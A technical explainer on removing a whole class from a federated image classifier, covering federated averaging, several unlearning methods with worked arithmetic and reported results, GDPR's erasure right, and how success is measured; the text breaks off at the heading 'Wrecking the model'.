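# Removing a class from a federated model: how it is done and what counts as success

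## Background: a shared model, scattered labels and a class to remove

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones or hospitals. Class unlearning tries to remove what a trained classifier learned from every example with a particular label, without retraining it from the start. In a federation, those examples are spread across many owners, and no single party can see them all. The field is young, and Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) counted 52 publications on all kinds of federated unlearning up to May 2024 in their survey, *SoK*. Researchers still disagree about what the model should do with examples of the removed class after unlearning.

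### What a classifier puts out

A classifier takes an input, say an X-ray, and computes one number for each label it knows. This number is the label's score, or logit. Most of the network works as a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers (the features). A last layer then multiplies the features by a separate set of weights for each label, and the result is that label's score. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

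pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose the model has three labels and gives an X-ray the scores 2 for pneumonia, 1 for tuberculosis and 0 for fracture. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities are the model's output distribution for that X-ray, and its prediction is the label with the highest probability, here pneumonia.

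The probabilities always add up to one. Delete the pneumonia score from the example, and the formula shares everything out between the two labels that are left: 73% for tuberculosis and 27% for fracture. A classifier of this kind has no way to decline, so an X-ray from a removed class will get some other label. (Some classifiers give every label its own separate yes-or-no probability instead, and those can answer with no label at all.)

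### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to train such a model across many owners is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it at Google, with mobile phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The data holders are called clients, and a central server coordinates them. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each one trains it for a while on its own examples and sends the changed weights back. The server then averages the weights it receives, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples.

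In this example, the three clients are a hospital called North with 200 X-rays, a hospital called East with 300, and a specialist clinic called West with 500. We follow only one of the model's weights to keep the arithmetic short. A small digit-reading network in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues had 1,663,370 weights.

1. The server sends out the model, in which this weight stands at 0.50.
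2. Each client trains on its own X-rays. The weight ends up at 0.90 at North, 0.60 at East and 0.40 at West.
3. The clients send these values to the server. The X-rays stay where they are.
4. The server computes (200 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.60 + 500 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 0.56, and the next round starts from there.

The last step makes unlearning hard. North's 0.90 came from all of its X-rays together, so nobody can tell from it how much of the change was due to the ones labelled "pneumonia". In the next round West starts from 0.56, which North's pneumonia X-rays helped to set, even if West has never held a pneumonia X-ray. After a hundred rounds, any one label has influenced every participant's updates.

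### Removing a class, a client or single examples

Here is what the three clients hold, by label:

| Client | Pneumonia | Fracture | Tuberculosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 80 | 0 | 200 |
| East | 60 | 240 | 0 | 300 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The unequal shares from row to row are known as label skew, and in real federations they are the normal state of affairs.

Write D for all the examples in the federation, and Dₖ(c) for the examples at client k that carry the label c. To remove class c is to remove the influence of the set

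F = D₁(c) ∪ D₂(c) ∪ … ∪ D_K(c),

that is, every example labelled c at every one of the K clients. Dhasade, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *QuickDrop*, define the request in this way, and so do Chen and Shu (2026), in *Lethe*, a benchmark for federated unlearning in medical imaging. In the table, removing pneumonia means removing 180 X-rays, 120 of them at North and 60 at East.

Removing the client North, by contrast, covers 200 X-rays, 80 of which show fractures. It leaves East's 60 pneumonia X-rays in place, so the model should still recognise pneumonia. The smallest requests cover single examples, such as the two X-rays of one patient at East. Formally, removing a class, a client or single examples is the same operation applied to different subsets, and *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) treats class and client removal as special cases of removing examples.

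Removing a client or a few examples usually leaves the model's task unchanged, but removing a class changes the list of labels, a larger difference than the set notation shows. Chen and Shu divided blood-cell images among 20 simulated clients and then removed one client. The original model had labelled 48.5% of that client's examples correctly, and a model trained from scratch without the client still labelled 40.7% correctly, presumably because other clients held cells of the same types. When Chen and Shu instead removed a whole class, accuracy on that class fell to nearly zero.

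West is the only client with tuberculosis X-rays, and it has no others, so removing the class and removing the client delete the same 500 X-rays. Both conditions are necessary for the two requests to coincide, as the definitions in the survey *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) make explicit. If West also had 50 fracture X-rays, removing the client would delete 550 X-rays, while removing the class would delete only 500.

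*SCALE* (2026), a paper on unlearning for mobile networks, uses "class unlearning" more narrowly, to mean that one client withdraws its own examples of a class while the other clients keep theirs. If North withdrew its 120 pneumonia X-rays, East's 60 would remain, and the model should still predict pneumonia. Results for this kind of request do not apply to removing a class from the whole federation.

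### The retrained model

Most researchers judge a removal against the model that the federation would have had if the class had never been in the data. Chen and Shu write FA(S) for the model that federated averaging produces from the data S. The original model is FA(D), and the retrained model is FA(D without F), which uses the same clients and procedure but leaves out F, the examples labelled c. An unlearning method starts from the original model and produces an unlearned model, which should be close to the retrained one but take a small fraction of the work to produce.

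Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different models, and there is no single retrained model to match. In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) therefore define a method as unlearning a class if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained without that class. Their retrained model also has fewer outputs than the original, because it has no score for a removed label.

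Even if the retrained model is the ideal, retraining is rarely practical in a working federation. Experimenters routinely retrain because they simulate the clients on their own machines and need the retrained model for comparison.

The most obvious obstacle to retraining is how long it takes. Chen and Shu trained most of their image classifiers for 150 rounds, but gave the unlearning methods they tested only five passes of unlearning, followed by five rounds of ordinary training to restore accuracy. Dhasade and colleagues report that their method removed a class 463 times faster than retraining did. Much of that speedup comes from their particular technique of replacing each client's data with a synthetic summary about 1% of the size.

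Some clients may also be unavailable for retraining. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on an unmetered wireless connection, and a phone that trained last spring may now belong to someone else. Suppose East has left the federation before the request to remove pneumonia arrives. Retraining on North and West would drop the pneumonia X-rays as intended, but it would also cut the fracture X-rays from 320 to 80. The resulting model would be a poor substitute for the one the full federation would have trained without pneumonia.

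The server cannot see the clients' data, so it can't sort X-rays by label. It can ask a client to leave some out, but it can't check that the client has done so. Romandini and colleagues point out that the server may not see the separate updates either, because some federations use cryptography to reveal only their combined total. If the server keeps old versions of the model, it can return to one from before the unwanted data arrived, but it then loses every later round of training. If several clients have held the class since the first round, no such version exists.

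Stopping training on the class and waiting for the model to forget it looks unreliable, though the evidence comes from removing a client rather than a class. Romandini and colleagues simulated 500 clients for 100 rounds, with one client leaving at round 50. When all clients held similar data, the departed client's influence was still visible at the end. When the data were strongly skewed, it faded after a few rounds.

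### Who would want a class gone

One reason to remove a class is that its labels turn out to be unreliable. *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital whose model predicts diagnoses from clinical notes. The hospital discovers that its labels for heart attacks came from an unreliable coding system. It wants the model to stop predicting heart attacks but to predict everything else as before. The example involves a single hospital, but the same thing could happen to a diagnosis that many hospitals share. Categories also go out of date as medicine changes.

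Poisoning is another reason to remove a class. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a digit reader trained on ordinary nines from honest clients and doctored images, all labelled "9", from compromised ones. Their target for removal is the whole class. This is drastic, because the honest nines go too and the model can no longer read a nine. Removing only the doctored images would be better, but a server without access to the data can't pick them out. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* that a malicious client might also try to damage the model by requesting the removal of data from an important class.

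The third reason comes from face recognition, where each class is a person. In an experiment in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026), the class to remove is one of 200 people, each with 400 training photographs. In *FedFace*, Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain (2021) trained a federated face recogniser across 1,000 simulated phones, each holding only pictures of its owner. Each client therefore corresponds to one person and one class, and is the sole holder of that class. Once in use, however, their system compares the features of two face images directly and does not use the class scores, so deleting a person's score would leave its answers unchanged.

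Papers on unlearning usually open with the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Chen and Shu write in their abstract that privacy law may require a federation to remove the influence of a hospital, a class or a patient. Article 17 is narrower. It entitles a person to the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her" on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions including public health and some scientific research. Article 4 defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable natural person.

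Article 17 gives people a right to the erasure of their own personal data. A pneumonia patient can therefore ask for her own X-rays to be erased, but not the whole pneumonia class. A hospital has no such right because it is not a natural person, whatever its contract with the federation may allow. The article would require the erasure of a whole medical category only if there were grounds to erase every record in it, for instance because the hospitals had collected all of them unlawfully. It does support removing a class that consists of one person's data, as in face recognition. The article does not mention trained models, so it is unclear how far the duty to erase extends to a model's weights.

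The definition may still change. The European Commission has proposed narrowing it, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

*Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023) raises a related objection to research practice. Experiments on class removal assume that the data to forget makes up an entire class, while a real request may concern one photograph of a car in a model that must still recognise cars. Also, if there are only two classes, removing one leaves nothing to classify. The objection is fair for deletion requests from individuals, but it is weaker for the bad diagnosis label, because the hospital does want to remove the whole category.

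### Four views of success

Suppose that North and East have had pneumonia removed from the shared model, and a doctor now gives it an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. On one view, the removal has succeeded if the model never predicts pneumonia, whatever it predicts instead. A second view, which Romandini and colleagues state as an ideal, is that the model should choose at random among the remaining classes. A third is that it should answer as a retrained model would. A fourth is that the class must be gone from the model's internal features as well as its answers.

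## How a label held by many clients is removed

Removal follows much the same steps however a federation defines success. After a request to remove a label, the clients check whether they have any examples of it, and some or all of those with examples help erase it from the model. Every client then removes the label from its local data, and ordinary training repairs the damage the erasure did to the model. Methods differ mainly in how they erase the label and which clients must be online to do it.

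### From the request to the recovery rounds

Suppose the hospitals North, East and West want to remove pneumonia from their shared model. The server receives only the name of the label. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, consider a service provider whose users mostly want a category deleted, but a committee of the hospitals could also make the request. The server has no list of which clients hold which labels, so it passes the label on and each client searches its own records. North finds 120 pneumonia X-rays, East finds 60 and West finds none.

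The simplest erasing step is gradient ascent. In ordinary training, a client measures the model's error on an example by the loss −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In gradient ascent, a holder takes its pneumonia X-rays and moves every weight the other way:

w ← w + η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

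Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. With each step the model gets worse at recognising pneumonia.

The server averages the holders' results as in federated averaging, except that it counts only pneumonia X-rays. Suppose the weight from the earlier example is 0.56, and ascent lowers it to 0.26 at North and 0.41 at East. The new value is (120 × 0.26 + 60 × 0.41) / 180 = 0.31. West has no pneumonia X-rays, so it does not take part in the round.

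The model uses the same weights for other classes, so ascent lowers accuracy on them too. Dhasade and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, which they divided among ten simulated clients. Two rounds of ascent cut accuracy on the removed class (trucks) to 0.75%, but left accuracy on the other nine at 48.69%. Two recovery rounds raised accuracy on those nine to 74.83%, close to the retrained model's 74.95%.

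Before the recovery rounds start, the holders have to remove the pneumonia X-rays from their training data. North then trains on 80 fracture X-rays, East on 240 and West on its 500 tuberculosis X-rays, so North's share in the average drops from 20% to about 10%. If East forgets to remove its 60 pneumonia X-rays, the model will relearn pneumonia from them in every recovery round. The server may not detect this unless it has test X-rays of its own.

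Recovery rounds can also continue the erasing, because every fracture X-ray in the recovery data lowers the pneumonia score as long as the model still has one. With softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong label's score equals that label's probability. If the model gives a fracture X-ray a 10% chance of pneumonia, the slope is 0.10, and training lowers the pneumonia score in proportion. The recovery data contains no pneumonia X-rays to raise it again. If the model never predicts pneumonia after recovery, the recovery rounds may be part of the reason, along with the erasing step.

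The size of this effect seems to vary a lot. In *FedCARE*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested NoT, a method that flips the sign of some of the model's weights and relies on further training to repair the model. At the end, the model still labelled 54.10% of the removed class correctly.

The server never receives an X-ray, but it gets more information than in ordinary training. It can identify which clients took part in the ascent rounds, and so which ones hold pneumonia X-rays. It also receives updates that North and East computed from those X-rays alone, unless the federation uses cryptography to hide the separate updates. West learns that the others want pneumonia removed. Every client received the original model in the last round of training, and the removal does not affect old copies on their machines.

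### Pruning the channels that respond to one class

An early method, from Wang and colleagues in 2021, works quite differently from gradient ascent, and later researchers still use it for comparison. It applies to convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers. Each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

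Wang and colleagues examined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One channel in its thirteenth layer responded to heads and another to writing. The writing channel helps the network recognise airliners and digital watches, but is mostly inactive for cats and dogs. If channels specialise in this way, the server can try to remove a class by cutting out the channels that help recognise it.

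To find those channels, each client runs its own images through the shared model. For every image, it sets the negative values in each channel to zero and averages the rest of the map into one number, the activation. Then it averages the activations over all its images of a class. With ten classes and a layer of 64 channels, this gives a table of 10 rows and 64 columns. The clients send their tables to the server, which averages them. A(c, j) denotes the averaged activation of channel j on class c.

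The server scores the channels with TF-IDF, a formula from text search that finds words typical of one document. A word scores highly if it occurs often in that document (term frequency, or TF) and in few others (inverse document frequency, or IDF). Wang and colleagues treat each channel as a word and each class as a document. For the removed class c and a layer with n channels,

TF(j) = A(c, j) / (A(c, 1) + A(c, 2) + … + A(c, n))

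IDF(j) = ln[(1 + number of classes) / (1 + m(j))]

where m(j) is the number of classes for which channel j is at or above the average channel in its layer. The score of a channel is TF × IDF.

Take a model with ten classes and a tiny layer of four channels, whose activations on the removed class are 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Channel | TF | At or above average for | IDF | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | all ten classes | ln(11/11) = 0 | 0 |
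| 2 | 0.3 | the removed class only | ln(11/2) = 1.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.2 | five other classes | ln(11/6) = 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.1 | no class | ln(11/1) = 2.40 | 0.24 |

Channel 1 responds most strongly to the removed class, but every other class also depends on it, so its score is zero and it is kept. Channel 2 is cut first. Channel 4 ranks second even though it hardly responds to anything, because the IDF is highest for a channel that is below average everywhere. Cutting such a channel probably does little harm, but it doesn't do much to remove the class either.

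The server deletes the highest-scoring channels in several layers at once. Wang and colleagues cut 5% for ResNets on CIFAR-10, and 10% or 15% in their other settings. The clients download the pruned model and train it as usual on data without the removed class until its accuracy recovers. To remove two classes, the server prunes for one and then the other before the clients start retraining.

A client without any examples of the removed class has an empty row in its table. This is harmless because, if the server counts the empty row as zeros, every activation in the averaged row shrinks by the same factor, and neither TF nor IDF changes. Clients with only a few examples are more of a problem because, in a plain average over clients, a hospital with one pneumonia X-ray counts as much as a hospital with 120.

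In the experiments, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which 25 took part in each round. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes of 600 images each, and removed the last class. Counted in training rounds, their method was 8.9 to 11.0 times as fast as retraining for ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, and 7.9 to 9.1 times for another family, VGG. On CIFAR-100 the speedups were 9.9 and 8.4. Here are the accuracies for ResNet20, the smallest ResNet they tried:

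| Model | CIFAR-10, removed class | CIFAR-10, remaining classes | CIFAR-100, removed class | CIFAR-100, remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.50% | 83.33% | 54.00% | 50.01% |
| After pruning | 0% | 20.79% | 0% | 5.38% |
| After recovery rounds | 0% | 86.40% | 0% | 57.17% |
| Retrained | 0% | 86.33% | 0% | 57.11% |

By these figures, the final model is as good as a retrained one, but pruning badly damages it along the way. Two of the larger networks scored exactly 11.11% after pruning, which is what a model that always gives the same answer would score on the nine remaining classes. Wang and colleagues take the 0% on the removed class as a sign that they cut the right channels, but a model this badly damaged would probably score 0% on that class anyway. Pruning the same number of channels at random would have been a useful check, but they instead compared their method with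 retraining and with a method that adds noise to the weights.

The seven-point gain on CIFAR-100 is also strange. Removing one class out of a hundred barely makes the task easier, so the original model had probably not finished learning before it was pruned.

Wang and colleagues then varied the label skew. They split the clients into one group per class and sent each image to its class's group with probability q. On CIFAR-10, q = 0.1 spreads every class evenly, and q = 1 gives each group of ten clients a single class.

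| Label skew (q) | Rounds needed | Accuracy on remaining classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 113 | 80.13% |
| 0.45 | 135 | 74.45% |
| 1.00 | 181 | 66.87% |

The noise-based method needed 610, 750 and 1,110 rounds, and the resulting models still recognised between 19% and 29% of the removed class. Wang and colleagues overstate their own method's robustness when they call it insensitive to how the data is distributed, since the number of rounds went up by 60%. Most of the slowdown may come from the recovery rounds, because federated averaging tends to perform poorly on skewed data even when no class has been removed.

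Dhasade and colleagues later tested the pruning method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and strong skew. Pruning took 61 seconds and left 11.58% accuracy on the remaining classes, about the level of guessing. Four recovery rounds took another 954 seconds, 94% of the total time, and brought accuracy to 73.96%, one point below the retrained model. The speedup was 7.1, in line with the original results. They also point out that pruning changes the network permanently. If the hospital with the unreliable heart-attack labels corrected them and wanted to restore the diagnosis, it could not simply teach the pruned model the class again.

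### What later methods need from the holders

Gradient ascent involves all the clients that hold the label, and pruning needs activations from at least some of them. Li and colleagues designed FedCARE so that only one of these clients does the erasing. For class removal, they suggest the client with the most examples, which for pneumonia is North. East drops its 60 X-rays and waits for the recovery rounds.

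North has no tuberculosis X-rays, so it can't tell whether a step that erases pneumonia will also ruin the model's ability to recognise tuberculosis. FedCARE addresses this with artificial images. Before any removal request arrives, the server uses no client data to train a generator, a small network that turns random noise and a label into an image. The server adjusts the generator until the shared model recognises the images as the intended labels, and also rewards smoothness and variety. North then uses the generator to make images of every class except pneumonia.

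North computes two directions in the space of weights. Moving along g raises the loss on its real pneumonia X-rays, and moving along r raises the loss on the artificial images of the other classes. Where the two overlap, North removes the overlap:

d = g − [max(0, g·r) / (r·r)] × r

For a model with only two weights, let g = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0). Then g·r = 6 and r·r = 4, so North subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and moves along d = (0, 4). This changes only the second weight, because the other classes depend on the first. The protection depends on the quality of the artificial images and holds only for small steps.

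Li and colleagues also changed the recovery rounds, fearing that ordinary training would bring back the erased knowledge. The clients freeze the feature extractor and train only the last layer. The server then removes any part of the averaged update that points back towards the original last layer. Their evidence for these safeguards comes from removing a client that had planted a hidden trigger in the model. The trigger still worked 45.77% of the time after ordinary recovery, but never worked when both safeguards were used.

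Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, found almost the reverse. In their federation, ordinary training on the other clients' data quickly wiped out a planted trigger, with no erasing step. The danger Li and colleagues describe is real in their setup but doesn't seem to be general.

Li and colleagues removed the frog class from a model that ten clients had trained on CIFAR-10. Under strong label skew, accuracy fell to 0% on frogs and was 83.93% on the other classes, against 83.96% for the retrained model. Removal took 301 seconds and retraining took 8,587, not counting the time to train the generator. With evenly spread data, accuracy was 0% on frogs and 83.34% on the other classes, against 84.69% for retraining. In that case, the client that did the erasing had only about a tenth of the frogs. The experiment can't show whether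 a tenth is enough to erase the class or whether the other clients completed the removal when they trained the last layer without frogs.

QuickDrop, a method by Dhasade and colleagues, instead uses all the holders but gives each one very little work. During the original training, every client builds a small synthetic dataset for each class it holds. The client starts from a few real examples and keeps adjusting them so that training on them changes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the full data. It makes one synthetic example per hundred real ones, rounding up, so North would keep two synthetic pneumonia X-rays and East one.

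When asked to remove a class, the clients that hold it run gradient ascent on their synthetic examples. On CIFAR-10, one round with 100 synthetic images reduced accuracy on trucks to 0.82%, against 0.81% for the retrained model. Two recovery rounds followed, using equal numbers of synthetic and real images. The whole removal took under 16 seconds. Accuracy on the remaining classes ended at 70.48%, about four and a half points below the retrained model. The clients can nearly close this gap by refining the synthetic images further, but the refinement takes as much computation as the original training.

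Removal is fast, but the clients have to make the synthetic images beforehand, during training. On CIFAR-10 this took 2,948 of the 5,360 seconds of training, roughly doubling the training time. Dhasade and colleagues expect the time saved on removals to make up for this when a federation gets many requests. It may never do so for hospitals that remove one diagnosis in ten years. A federation that has already finished training without synthetic data can't use the method, but it can still use pruning.

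If the federation removed the class because it had no right to the data, the holders should delete the synthetic examples along with the originals. Each synthetic example starts as a copy of a real image, so a client with a single pneumonia X-ray would keep one that began as that patient's X-ray. Dhasade and colleagues keep the synthetic examples after a removal so that the model can learn the class again on request. This works well, with accuracy on the class returning to 74.39% in a test with 20 clients.

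FedMemPrune, the method of Wei and colleagues, erases a class without using any of its examples. It is based on the idea that a network stores what is peculiar to the removed data in weights that the remaining data hardly uses. The clients compute one gradient on their remaining data and send it to the server. The server averages the gradients and resets the weights with the smallest averaged gradients to fresh random numbers, as at the start of training. Recovery rounds follow.

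Wei and colleagues developed this method for removing clients and extended it to classes. They reset 20% of the weights and removed the aeroplane class from a CIFAR-10 model trained by ten clients. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell to 0% with both even and skewed data. With even data, test accuracy was 68.45%, compared with 67.52% for the retrained model. With skewed data, it was 71.32%, compared with 68.44% for the retrained model. They consider classes easier to remove than clients because classes have less in common with each other than clients do.

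But there is again some doubt about whether the reset or the recovery rounds erased the class, because the class experiment included a comparison with retraining but not with recovery rounds alone. The client-removal experiments did include recovery rounds alone. With nearly even data, these left 99.60% accuracy on the departed client's examples, so the reset clearly mattered there. In a class removal, however, no client trains on the class any more, and the recovery rounds themselves push its score down, so the reset may have contributed much less.

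*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) also describes a method that resets weights and then retrains briefly, but it resets the weights most sensitive to the removed data. It measures sensitivity by the second derivative of the loss, an idea from statistics. If the loss on the pneumonia X-rays rises sharply when a weight moves slightly in either direction, those X-rays determine the weight's value precisely, so the weight carries information about them. If the loss barely changes, the X-rays had little influence on the weight. The derivative has to be computed on the removed data, so unlike FedMemPrune, this method needs help at some point from the clients that hold that data.

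The choice between these two ways of selecting weights may not matter very much in practice, though they seem to contradict each other. Wei and colleagues compared their selection method with four others that pick weights important to the removed data, again for removing a client. After the recovery rounds, the four alternatives reached test accuracies between 70.29% and 74.65%. Their own method reached 73.67%, and the retrained model reached 74.79%.

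### What the clients send and what it reveals

The table compares the erasing steps only. All of these methods need recovery rounds afterwards.

| Method | What clients send | Who has to take part | What the server can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning (Wang and colleagues) | One number per class and channel | Some of the holders | Which classes each client holds, and their average activations |
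| Gradient ascent on real data | A full set of weights | All available holders | Which clients hold the class |
| FedCARE (Li and colleagues) | A full set of weights | One client with many examples | Who that client is, and its update from the removed class |
| QuickDrop (Dhasade and colleagues) | A full set of weights | Holders that prepared synthetic data | Which clients hold the class |
| FedMemPrune (Wei and colleagues) | One gradient on the remaining data | Clients with other classes | Nothing directly about the removed class |

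Pruning needs the least communication for the erasing step. With ten classes and a standard ResNet20, which has 688 channels in its convolutional layers, a client sends 6,880 numbers, compared with about 270,000 weights in an ordinary round. This saving hardly matters overall, because the recovery rounds need far more traffic. Even in the easiest case that Wang and colleagues report for varying skew, recovery takes 113 rounds with 25 clients each. QuickDrop needs only three rounds in total. In FedCARE's recovery rounds, clients change only the last layer, so they could leave the rest out of their messages.

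Wang and colleagues argue that sending activations avoids leaking the raw data. The images themselves do stay with the clients, but the average over one image is just that image's activations, so a hospital with a single pneumonia X-ray would send the server a description of one patient's picture. The server only needs the average over all clients. If the federation used cryptography to reveal only the combined total, the server could still compute every score, and the total wouldn't show which clients hold the class.

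The same protection does not help in FedCARE's erasing step. If only one client sends an update, the total is that client's update, so the server sees the change that North computed from its pneumonia X-rays and some artificial images.

### Absent clients and sole holders

Experiments usually assume that the clients holding the label are available when the server needs them. Dhasade and colleagues tested QuickDrop with 100 clients on a dataset of house-number photographs. Only ten random clients took part in each round of training and recovery, while all 100 took part in the erasing step. QuickDrop reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0.81%, but a federation of phones can't count on every client taking part.

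Missing a few of the clients that hold the class is probably not serious. If East is offline when the others remove pneumonia, North can still run gradient ascent on its 120 X-rays, and the result should carry over as long as pneumonia looks similar at both hospitals. The even case in FedCARE's experiments supports this. Removal is harder when the class is thinly spread. If thousands of phones each hold one or two examples, even the client with the most has very little data to use.

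Suppose instead that East has left the federation for good. Retraining would lose East's 240 fracture X-rays. Unlike retraining, an unlearning method may keep some of their benefit, because the original model has already learned from them. That benefit could fade during recovery, though, because only North's 80 fracture X-rays are left to train the model on fractures.

A class is harder to remove when only one client holds it, because a random draw of 25 of 100 clients leaves that client out 75% of the time. If ten clients share the class, as in the most skewed setting of Wang and colleagues, the draw misses all ten only about 5% of the time. When no holder is drawn, the server has no activations for the removed class, and the TF formula divides zero by zero. The server would then have to wait until a holder is drawn, or ask one to take part.

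In the running example, the options for removing tuberculosis depend on whether West is still online. If it is, West can erase the class by itself, and it then has no data left for the recovery rounds. If West has left, nobody can run gradient ascent on real tuberculosis X-rays or measure which channels respond to them. FedMemPrune would still work, since it uses only the remaining data. The server could perhaps also use FedCARE's generator to make artificial tuberculosis X-rays and run gradient ascent on those, though Li and colleagues use the generator only to protect the remaining classes.

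Wei and colleagues tested something close to this. In their most skewed setting, every client held a single class of CIFAR-10, and they removed one client. Accuracy on that client's class fell to 0% with FedMemPrune, with retraining, and with recovery rounds alone. They conclude that further training is enough when the removed data has nothing in common with the rest. But the models barely worked. The retrained one scored 13.92% on the test images, where random guessing would score 10%. Such a model would get most classes wrong anyway, so the 0% is weak evidence.

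Clients that are offline during a removal can also undo it later. A hospital that missed the removal still has X-rays labeled pneumonia, and if it rejoins and trains on them as before, the model starts learning to recognize pneumonia again. The server therefore has to repeat the removal instruction to every returning client for as long as the federation keeps training.

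## The view that the class need only never be predicted

Researchers usually judge a class removal successful if the unlearned model labels none of the removed class's test examples correctly and its accuracy on the remaining classes is close to that of a model retrained without the class. Romandini and colleagues give this standard for federated unlearning, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes accuracy-based measures as the most widely used in unlearning generally.

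Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, combine the two accuracies into a single distance from the retrained model:

Δ = |Rᵤ − Rᵣ| + |Fᵤ − Fᵣ|

Here R is accuracy on the remaining classes and F is accuracy on the removed class, for the unlearned model (u) and the retrained model (r). Suppose the retrained model correctly labels 90% of fracture and tuberculosis X-rays and none of the pneumonia X-rays. An unlearned model that scores 88% on fracture and tuberculosis and 3% on pneumonia has a Δ of 2 + 3 = 5 points.

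### The case for two accuracies

The test needs only some labelled examples and one pass through the model for each. It also measures what users notice. Doctors at North see the label the model prints, and the hospital with the unreliable heart-attack codes wants the heart-attack label to stop appearing.

Zero accuracy on the removed class is the right target because a model retrained without that class also scores zero. It sees no examples with that label, so it does not learn to predict it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, models trained without certain classes scored 0.00% on them in all six settings, which ranged from one missing class to 20. Removing a client is different because other clients often hold the same classes, in which case a score of zero would be a sign of damage.

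Since Fᵣ is always zero, a federation needs the retrained model only for its accuracy on the remaining classes, and it may not need even that. Muizz and colleagues tuned three unlearning methods on three datasets, first by choosing the settings with the lowest Δ. They then tuned without the retrained model, choosing the settings with the highest accuracy on the remaining classes from those that gave zero accuracy on the removed class. The two rules agreed in eight of nine cases, and in the ninth the second rule was only 0.03 points worse. The researchers tuned and reported results on the same test images, which probably makes both rules look better than they are. Still, tuning without a retrained model is an advantage for hospitals that can't retrain.

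### Hiding the label

The easiest way to ensure that a class is never predicted is to switch off its output. Muizz and colleagues set the removed class's weights in the last layer to zero and its bias (a constant added to the score) to −10,000. Softmax then gives the class a probability of practically zero, and the probabilities of the other classes keep their old proportions. This changes 513 of the roughly 11 million parameters in their network, a ResNet-18. The earlier layers don't change, so the model still computes the same features for an image of the removed class.

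They compared this mask with three unlearning methods. Their own, UnAct, weakens the channels that respond most to the removed class. The other two, SSD and LFSSD, weaken the weights that matter much more to the removed class than to the training data as a whole. The table gives Δ in percentage points, averaged over five removed classes. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its labels grouped into 20 broader ones.

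| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| UnAct | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| SSD | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| LFSSD | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The mask is as good as any of the other methods, and it uses no images. The server could apply it alone, without finding out which hospitals hold pneumonia X-rays.

Anyone who looked at the weights would spot a bias of −10,000. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, made a mask that is harder to spot. They froze everything in a ResNet-18 except the last layer, and trained that layer to reproduce the original model's outputs with the removed class masked. On CIFAR-10 this took 6.2 seconds, roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the five unlearning methods they compared it with. All six models misclassified every image of the removed class. The model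 with the trained mask also came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference test, and second closest in output distribution. Stricter tests of the outputs might therefore not have caught it.

Whether a mask is enough depends on why the class has to be removed. It may be enough for the hospital with the bad heart-attack codes, because it removes the label, leaves the other diagnoses unchanged, and can be lifted if the hospital later wants the old diagnosis back. If the federation had no right to the data, a mask solves very little, because the model still uses features it learned from that data. The two accuracies are the same in both situations.

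### FedQUIT, a softer mask

In *FedQUIT*, Mora, Valerio and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea but let it change the whole network. They designed the method to remove clients and single examples, though others have since applied it to classes. The client keeps a frozen copy of the shared model and runs its own examples through it. For each example, the client replaces the correct label's score with the lowest score the model gave any label. It then trains a second copy to match the altered outputs.

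The X-ray from earlier had scores of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for tuberculosis and 0 for fracture. FedQUIT lowers the pneumonia score to 0, and softmax then gives probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. A full mask would give 0%, 73% and 27%. In both cases tuberculosis is 2.7 times as likely as fracture, as in the original model.

Mora and colleagues keep these proportions on purpose. North has no tuberculosis X-rays to train on, but the shared model's outputs on North's own X-rays reflect some of what the model learned about tuberculosis elsewhere. The training also has a natural end, because nothing is left to correct once the outputs match the target.

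### Wrecking the model

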